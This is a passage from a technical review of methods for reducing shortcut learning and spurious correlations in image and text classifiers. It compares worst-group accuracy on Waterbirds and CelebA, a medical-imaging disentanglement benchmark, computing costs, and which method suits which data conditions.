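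| Roder and Schweighofer | ResNet-50 features, minority groups missing | 15.1 |

Missing minority groups cause the largest drop. Without these groups, last-layer retraining can only balance landbirds on land against waterbirds on water, so the background still predicts every label. But the last two rows differ by 33 points even though both studies removed the same groups, so implementation details must matter too.

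Pretraining matters most when minority examples are present. With minority examples, ERM reached 32.2% when Li and colleagues trained from scratch and 74.9% when Roder and Schweighofer started from a pretrained ResNet-50. Without minority examples, it reached 23.9% in Pal and colleagues' tests on small images and 33.4% with the pretrained network. The Waterbirds results for Chroma-VAE and SITAR without minority examples come from the small images, so they aren't comparable with results from pretrained networks.

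Studies also use group labels at different stages. Roder and Schweighofer used them in Group DRO's loss but decided when to stop training by ordinary validation accuracy. SITAR's 87.3% result used group labels only to select the model. A method described as free of group labels may therefore avoid them only in training, or in both training and model selection.

Many tables also include baseline results copied from earlier papers. In *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) report 91.2% on Waterbirds for their own method, SCER, and 78.6% for Group DRO. They took the Waterbirds and CelebA results for all six baselines from three earlier papers. SCER's lead over Group DRO would shrink from 12.6 points to 9.0 if it were measured against the 82.2% that Roder and Schweighofer found for Group DRO.

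Average accuracy is even harder to compare, because Roder and Schweighofer weight every test image equally. The hypothetical classifier with 60% accuracy on both minority groups would average 80% under their weighting, compared with 98% under Sagawa and colleagues' weights.

### With group labels and minority examples

When both are available, several methods without an autoencoder reach about 90% accuracy on the worst group. The results in this table come from ResNet-50, except in the two rows for CLIP and SigLIP 2.

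| Method | Reported by | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | Roder and Schweighofer | 82.2 | not tested |
| Group DRO | Park and colleagues, copied | 78.6 | 89.0 |
| Resampling | Park and colleagues, copied | 77.7 | 87.4 |
| Progressive data expansion | Park and colleagues, copied | 90.3 | 91.0 |
| SCER | Park and colleagues | 91.2 | 91.4 |
| Last-layer retraining | Roder and Schweighofer | 90.7 | not tested |
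| Last-layer retraining, CLIP | Zaazou and Thomas | 91.3 | not tested |
| Last-layer retraining, SigLIP 2 | Zaazou and Thomas | 92.2 | not tested |

Progressive data expansion starts with a group-balanced subset and gradually adds the remaining training data. SCER builds on Group DRO and pursues the same aim as the group-aware autoencoders, but without a decoder. It computes the average feature vector of each group. The differences between groups with the same label and different backgrounds give a spurious direction $\Delta_s$, and the differences between groups with different labels on the same background give a core direction $\Delta_c$. Training then adds

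$$\lambda_s\,\mathrm{cor}(w,\Delta_s)\,\lVert\Delta_s\rVert-\lambda_c\,\mathrm{cor}(w,\Delta_c)\,\lVert\Delta_c\rVert$$

to the worst-group loss, where $w$ holds the classifier's weights, $\mathrm{cor}$ measures how closely they align with a direction, and the two $\lambda$ set the strength of each term. The norms take the covariance of the features into account.

No autoencoder method described so far clearly improves on these results. On Waterbirds with ResNet-50, SITAR reached 87.3%, SAE muting 83.6% and the linear group-aware autoencoder 81.7%. The linear autoencoder was at a disadvantage because Darbinyan and colleagues did not fine-tune the underlying network on the task. Adding CODA to Group DRO improved the result on CelebA by one point, and CODA was clearly ahead only on the coloured digits with 100 groups.

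### When minority examples are missing

Suppose all waterbirds in the training set appear on water and all landbirds on land. Liu and colleagues, who developed SupER, point out that one could rename the task "classify the background" without changing any image or numerical label, and the background would then be the core feature. Images and labels alone therefore can't determine which feature a classifier should use, so any successful method needs another source of information. SupER uses the word "bird", while Chroma-VAE relies on the assumption that the shortcut is the more compact feature.

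Methods that rely on minority examples have no such source. Roder and Schweighofer compared several of them with their own method, AutoBackSwap, which learns the bird's location from a few images. The table gives worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds.

| Method | Extra information | With minority groups | Without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | None | 74.9 | 33.4 |
| Last-layer retraining | Group labels for a balanced set | 90.7 | 15.1 |
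| Automatic feature reweighting | None in the loss | 78.6 | 22.2 |
| Group DRO | Group labels | 82.2 | 27.6 |
| CORAL | Group labels | 78.4 | 22.0 |
| Chang, Adam and Goldenberg (2021) | Exact bird masks for all images | 85.7 | 79.1 |
| AutoBackSwap | Coarse bird masks for 287 images | above 92.7 | 92.2 |

Automatic feature reweighting (AFR) refits the last layer with more weight on examples that are hard for the original network, and CORAL aligns feature statistics across backgrounds. When there were no minority groups, AFR, CORAL, Group DRO and last-layer retraining all did worse than ERM.

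AutoBackSwap changes the training images in three steps:

1. Divide 287 training images into patches, mark each patch as bird or background, and train a small detector on these labels. Use the detector to find the bird in every training image.
2. Cut out the birds and fill the holes with an inpainting network, which gives complete backgrounds.
3. Paste each bird onto a background from a randomly chosen class, after randomly resizing, shifting and rotating the bird. Train an ordinary classifier on the results.

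This recombination has the same purpose as CODA's exchange of codes, but it copies the bird's pixels instead of decoding them. The quality of the backgrounds hardly matters, since filling the holes with the image's average colour lowered worst-group accuracy by only about two points. Masks that missed parts of the bird did much more harm than masks that included some background, perhaps because they left part of the original bird in the background image.

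The advantage also held on generated pictures of vehicles, where AutoBackSwap reached 87.2% on the worst group, against 9.5% for ERM and 4.8% for Group DRO. On generated pictures of four dog breeds, however, CLIP with no training on the task sometimes did better. In one of the six tests, its worst-group accuracy was 90.3%, compared with 72.5% for AutoBackSwap. Roder and Schweighofer suggest that dogs are common in the training data of models like CLIP, and that the breeds in that data are not strongly linked to these backgrounds.

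### Background-invariant features for CLIP and SigLIP 2

Zaazou and Thomas remove the influence of backgrounds from the image encoder itself, before anyone trains it on the biased dataset. Their method, Background-invariant Anchor Pre-training (BAP), uses cut-out objects and a large collection of backgrounds:

1. Paste one object onto $K$ random backgrounds, encode the results with the original model, and average the embeddings. This average is the object's anchor.
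2. Paste the object onto new backgrounds and train the encoder so that all the resulting embeddings point in the same direction as the anchor.
3. Freeze the encoder and fit a linear classifier to its features on the biased dataset.

The averaging works if the embedding of a scene is roughly the sum of an object vector and a background vector, $z\approx v_{\mathrm{obj}}+v_{\mathrm{bg}}$. The anchor is then

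$$a\approx v_{\mathrm{obj}}+\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}v_{\mathrm{bg}}^{(k)}.$$

With many backgrounds, the second term approaches the same vector for every object, so it carries no information about the class. Zaazou and Thomas checked the assumption on 300,000 composite images by comparing the embedding of each whole scene with the sum of its parts' embeddings. The cosine similarity was about 0.9 for SigLIP 2, about 0.8 for CLIP, and between 0.63 and 0.75 for image models trained without text.

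On Waterbirds without minority examples, BAP reached a worst-group accuracy of 91.8% with CLIP and 92.7% with SigLIP 2, compared with 24.5% and 21.9% for a linear classifier on the original features. Much of this gain comes from training on composite images of birds on random backgrounds. In a control experiment, Zaazou and Thomas trained the encoders on the same composites with ordinary class labels and reached 71.4% and 76.8%. That accounts for roughly 70% of the improvement with CLIP and 78% with SigLIP 2.

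Replacing the anchors with one arbitrary vector for each class still gave 90.2% accuracy on the composite images, but only 11.7% on real photographs. Mapping many backgrounds to one target can therefore suppress the background even without the anchors, which Zaazou and Thomas compare to the bottleneck of a β-VAE. The anchors preserve what the original model learned about the object.

BAP's bird cut-outs and backgrounds came from the same two collections that Sagawa and colleagues used to build Waterbirds, so this test suits it well. But BAP also helped on real photographs of animals and vehicles. It raised worst-group accuracy in telling cars from trucks by 30 points over the original CLIP features, even though the cut-outs included no trucks.

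The study is also one of the few to directly compare a sparse-autoencoder (SAE) method with an alternative. Zaazou and Thomas ran DIAL, which removes SAE directions from image embeddings, on the same models. The table gives worst-group accuracy without a trained classifier.

| Task and model | Original | DIAL | BAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, CLIP | 51.3 | 59.7 | 72.1 |
| Waterbirds, SigLIP 2 | 50.9 | 56.4 | 59.1 |
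| Gender of people in stereotyped scenes, CLIP | 48.3 | 53.8 | 57.1 |
| Gender of people in stereotyped scenes, SigLIP 2 | 64.2 | 65.2 | 71.8 |
| Cars and trucks, CLIP | 56.5 | 58.3 | 63.1 |

BAP outperformed DIAL in every comparison, but it retrains the encoder and needs cut-outs, while DIAL leaves the encoder unchanged. DIAL's results also depend strongly on the SAE, so a different SAE might have narrowed the gap. With a classifier trained on the biased data, BAP's results were far higher than the Waterbirds figures in this table.

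BAP can work with few cut-outs. With 50 objects, each placed on at least 16 backgrounds, it came within three points of its result with the full set of about 5,000. With rectangular boxes instead of exact outlines, worst-group accuracy was 82.5%. Zaazou and Thomas acknowledge that the method wouldn't work on CelebA, because gender is part of the same face as the hair. AutoBackSwap has the same limitation. Autoencoder methods have also achieved little on diffuse features of the object itself when minority examples are missing. Their best result from pixels in this setting is SITAR's 58.9% on CelebA.

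### Whitening the features

A simple change to the features can help when the data include minority examples but no group labels. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (Holstege, Wouters and colleagues, 2026) whitens the features from the last hidden layer of a trained network, then fits a linear classifier to them. Whitening gives each feature a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 and removes correlations between features.

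Let $x$ be the feature vector of an image after subtracting the mean, and let $\Sigma=U\Lambda U^\top$ be the covariance matrix of the features. The columns of $U$ are directions along which the features vary without correlation, and the entries $\lambda_k$ of the diagonal matrix $\Lambda$ are the variances along them. The whitened features are

$$\tilde x=\Lambda^{-1/2}U^\top x.$$

A linear classifier's score can be written in either form, $w^\top x=v^\top\tilde x$, where $v_k$ measures how strongly direction $k$ influences the score. Regularised logistic regression penalises large weights, and in terms of $v$ the ordinary penalty is

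$$\lVert w\rVert^2=\sum_k\frac{v_k^2}{\lambda_k}.$$

Suppose the background has variance 25 and the bird has variance 1. For both to have the same influence on the score, the penalty must be 25 times as large for the bird, so the classifier tends to use the background. After whitening, the penalty is $\sum_k v_k^2$, which is the same for both. Holstege and colleagues show that the preference exists even without an explicit penalty. When a linear classifier can separate the training data, gradient descent approaches the solution with the smallest $\lVert w\rVert$, which again favours directions with large variance.

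Standardising each feature separately does not remove the extra variance that correlated features share. If 100 neurons respond to water identically, each has variance 1 after standardisation, but their shared direction still has variance 100, which whitening reduces to 1.

They tested the idea on artificial data with a core feature and a spurious feature that are equally noisy. The spurious feature agrees with the label 90% of the time, and its signal is five times as large as the core feature's. For the case with more noise features than examples, they derived the weights that the whitened classifier approaches as the dataset grows. With the values from their simulation, the core signal contributes about 0.97 to the score and the spurious signal about 0.02. Making the spurious signal larger doesn't change these contributions, because its weight shrinks in proportion.

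On Waterbirds, whitening raised worst-group accuracy by 13.5 points over the same classifier on unchanged features, and by 23.6 points over the classifier on standardised features. It also brought a significant gain on CelebA. Holstege and colleagues used no autoencoder and no group labels, even to choose the penalty strength. Both classifiers gave the two classes equal weight, so class balancing can't explain the difference. The 13.5-point gain is close to the 15.4 points from SAE muting with 25 labelled images per group, although the two studies started from different baselines.

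The difference was not statistically significant on MultiNLI, where the task is to decide whether the second sentence in a pair follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. The spurious attribute is a negation word in the second sentence. Whitening moved the classifier towards less dominant features but did not make it more robust. Negation may not be a dominant feature, and a classifier may need it to recognise some contradictions. Whitening helps when the shortcut causes much of the variation in the features, but it could do harm when the core feature causes much of that variation.

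Adding whitening to last-layer retraining and AFR improved both methods on Waterbirds but did not significantly improve worst-group accuracy on CelebA or MultiNLI. Adding it to NeuronTune, a method that deletes suspect neurons, lowered worst-group accuracy on MultiNLI by 0.8 points.

These results add to the doubts about reconstruction. A linear autoencoder trained on squared error keeps the directions with the largest variance, which are the ones a linear classifier already overuses. Worst-group accuracy fell when Darbinyan and colleagues kept only these directions of the raw ResNet-50 features.

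### A benchmark on medical images

*Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* by Müller and Berens compares ways of separating a disease from a known confounder. Each network encodes an image as four numbers. In the methods that split this code, one linear classifier predicts the disease from two of the numbers, another predicts the confounder from the other two, and the loss penalises dependence between the two pairs. The design resembles that of the label-guided autoencoders, but none of the methods has a decoder or a reconstruction loss.

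Besides ERM, the benchmark covers five approaches:

- Rebalancing repeats images from the rarer combinations of disease and confounder.
- Adversarial training uses one shared code and trains the encoder to make a confounder classifier fail.
- Distance correlation compares the distances between images in the two parts of the code and is zero only if the parts are independent.
- MINE trains an extra network to estimate the mutual information between the parts.
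- Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares the distribution of one part with that of the other.

Müller and Berens also combined rebalancing with each of the last four. They used three datasets. The first contains handwritten digits, labelled as 0–4 or 5–9, with stroke thickness as the confounder. The second contains chest X-rays from CheXpert. The task is to detect fluid around the lungs, and the confounder is the patient's sex. The third contains retinal scans. The task is to find deposits called drusen, and the confounder is an artificial filter that imitates scanner noise.

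In training, 95% of the images had the usual combination of label and confounder, while in the hardest test 95% had the reverse. The table gives the AUC in that test, multiplied by 100. The fifth column shows how accurately a nearest-neighbour classifier recovered the patient's sex from the disease part of the X-ray code or, for adversarial training, from the shared code. Guessing would be 50% accurate. The last column gives the training time on the X-rays.

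| Method | Digits | X-rays | Retinal scans | Sex recovered, X-rays | Minutes, X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 88 ± 3 | 46 ± 4 | 74 ± 15 | 85 | 6 |
| Rebalancing | 97 ± 0 | 84 ± 5 | 90 ± 9 | 67 | 2 |
| Adversarial | 96 ± 1 | 64 ± 4 | 93 ± 5 | 69 | 19 |
| Adversarial, rebalanced | 96 ± 1 | 72 ± 9 | 92 ± 4 | 61 | 8 |
| Distance correlation | 92 ± 1 | 49 ± 9 | 88 ± 5 | 76 | 14 |
| Distance correlation, rebalanced | 98 ± 0 | 85 ± 4 | 98 ± 0 | 54 | 3 |
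| MINE | 98 ± 1 | 85 ± 3 | 97 ± 1 | 52 | 52 |
| MINE, rebalanced | 97 ± 1 | 84 ± 3 | 97 ± 2 | 50 | 23 |
| MMD | 91 ± 1 | 49 ± 4 | 82 ± 3 | 82 | 5 |
| MMD, rebalanced | 97 ± 1 | 77 ± 3 | 93 ± 4 | 60 | 1 |

Müller and Berens conclude that combining rebalancing with disentanglement works better than rebalancing alone. In this test, the evidence comes mainly from the retinal scans, where adding distance correlation improved the result by eight points, but the result for rebalancing varied by nine points between runs. Distance correlation added one point on the digits and X-rays. Adding adversarial training or MMD to rebalancing lowered the result on the X-rays by 12 and 7 points respectively.

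Disentanglement made a clearer difference to the code itself. Rebalancing alone left enough information to recover the patient's sex 67% of the time, and adding distance correlation reduced this to 54%. That matters if someone later trains another classifier on the code, but less for the original classifier. For example, on the digits with rebalancing and MMD, a nearest-neighbour classifier recovered stroke thickness from the digit part 98% of the time, yet the AUC on the reversed images was still 97.

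MMD's results are probably weak because its penalty is small whenever the two parts of the code have the same distribution, even if they are not independent. If one part were an exact copy of the other, the penalty would be practically zero. The Variational Fair Autoencoder avoids this problem by comparing the codes of examples with different attribute values. Müller and Berens suggest that MMD may be sensitive to the distribution of the features.

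Distance correlation hardly helped on the X-rays until the data were rebalanced. One would expect this, because enforcing independence conflicts with biased labels. However, that conflict doesn't explain why MINE worked without rebalancing.

How much the methods helped depended on how strongly the confounder predicted the label. On the digits, no method substantially outperformed ERM when the confounder and label agreed 85% of the time or less. At 98% agreement, the best gained 25 to 30 points on the digits and 40 to 50 on the retinal scans. On the X-rays, several methods already helped at 70% to 85% agreement.

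### Computing cost

The benchmark shows that a more elaborate penalty can add far more training time than its gains justify. On the digits, rebalancing converged in one minute, rebalancing with distance correlation in three, and MINE in 501, partly because MINE updates its extra network many times for each update of the encoder. On the retinal scans, the three methods took six, ten and 76 minutes, respectively.

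Whitening and last-layer retraining need even less compute once the network is trained, because they fit only a linear classifier to stored features. Group DRO needs a full training run. AutoBackSwap adds a small detector and one pass of inpainting over the training set, and BAP adds a round of training for the whole encoder.

Image-generating autoencoders are among the most compute-intensive options. CODA's CelebA autoencoder alone took about 45 hours to train. The compute needed for SAE methods depends mainly on whether a suitable SAE already exists. If it does, muting latents requires little more than encoding the labelled images. If not, someone has to train one first, and DIAL's results suggest that a small dataset like Waterbirds may not be enough to do so.

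### Which method suits which conditions

Few of these methods have been tested together in the same experiment, so several entries in the table are based on a single study. A compact shortcut is a feature like the colour of a digit, while a diffuse shortcut is spread over the image or text.

| Group labels | Minority examples | Shortcut | Retraining possible | Better-supported choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
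| For the training set | Present | Either | Yes | Group-balanced sampling, Group DRO or last-layer retraining. An autoencoder has added little, except with many very small groups. |
| About 200 per group | Present | Either | Last layer only | Last-layer retraining, which matched SAE muting on ResNet-50 and beat it on AlexNet |
| About 25 per group | Present | Either | No | SAE muting on ResNet-50. On AlexNet, it improved on the original network but lost to last-layer retraining on Waterbirds. |
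| None | Present | Diffuse and dominant in the features | Last layer only | Whitening before fitting a linear classifier |
| None | Missing | Compact | Yes | Chroma-VAE or SITAR, mainly on the evidence of coloured digits |
| None | Missing | Diffuse, in the background | Yes | Background swapping, or BAP for models such as CLIP. Both need some object masks. |
| None | Missing | Diffuse, part of the object itself | Yes | Evidence lacking. Chroma-VAE and SITAR beat ERM on CelebA but stayed close to guessing. |
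| None | Not needed | Diffuse, in the background | No | DIAL for CLIP, with gains that depend on the model and the SAE |
| None | Missing | Diffuse, in text | No | SHIFT, on the evidence of one pair of professions and one small language model |
| For a balanced set | Present | Diffuse, in text | No | Evidence lacking for a choice between SAE ablation and LEACE |
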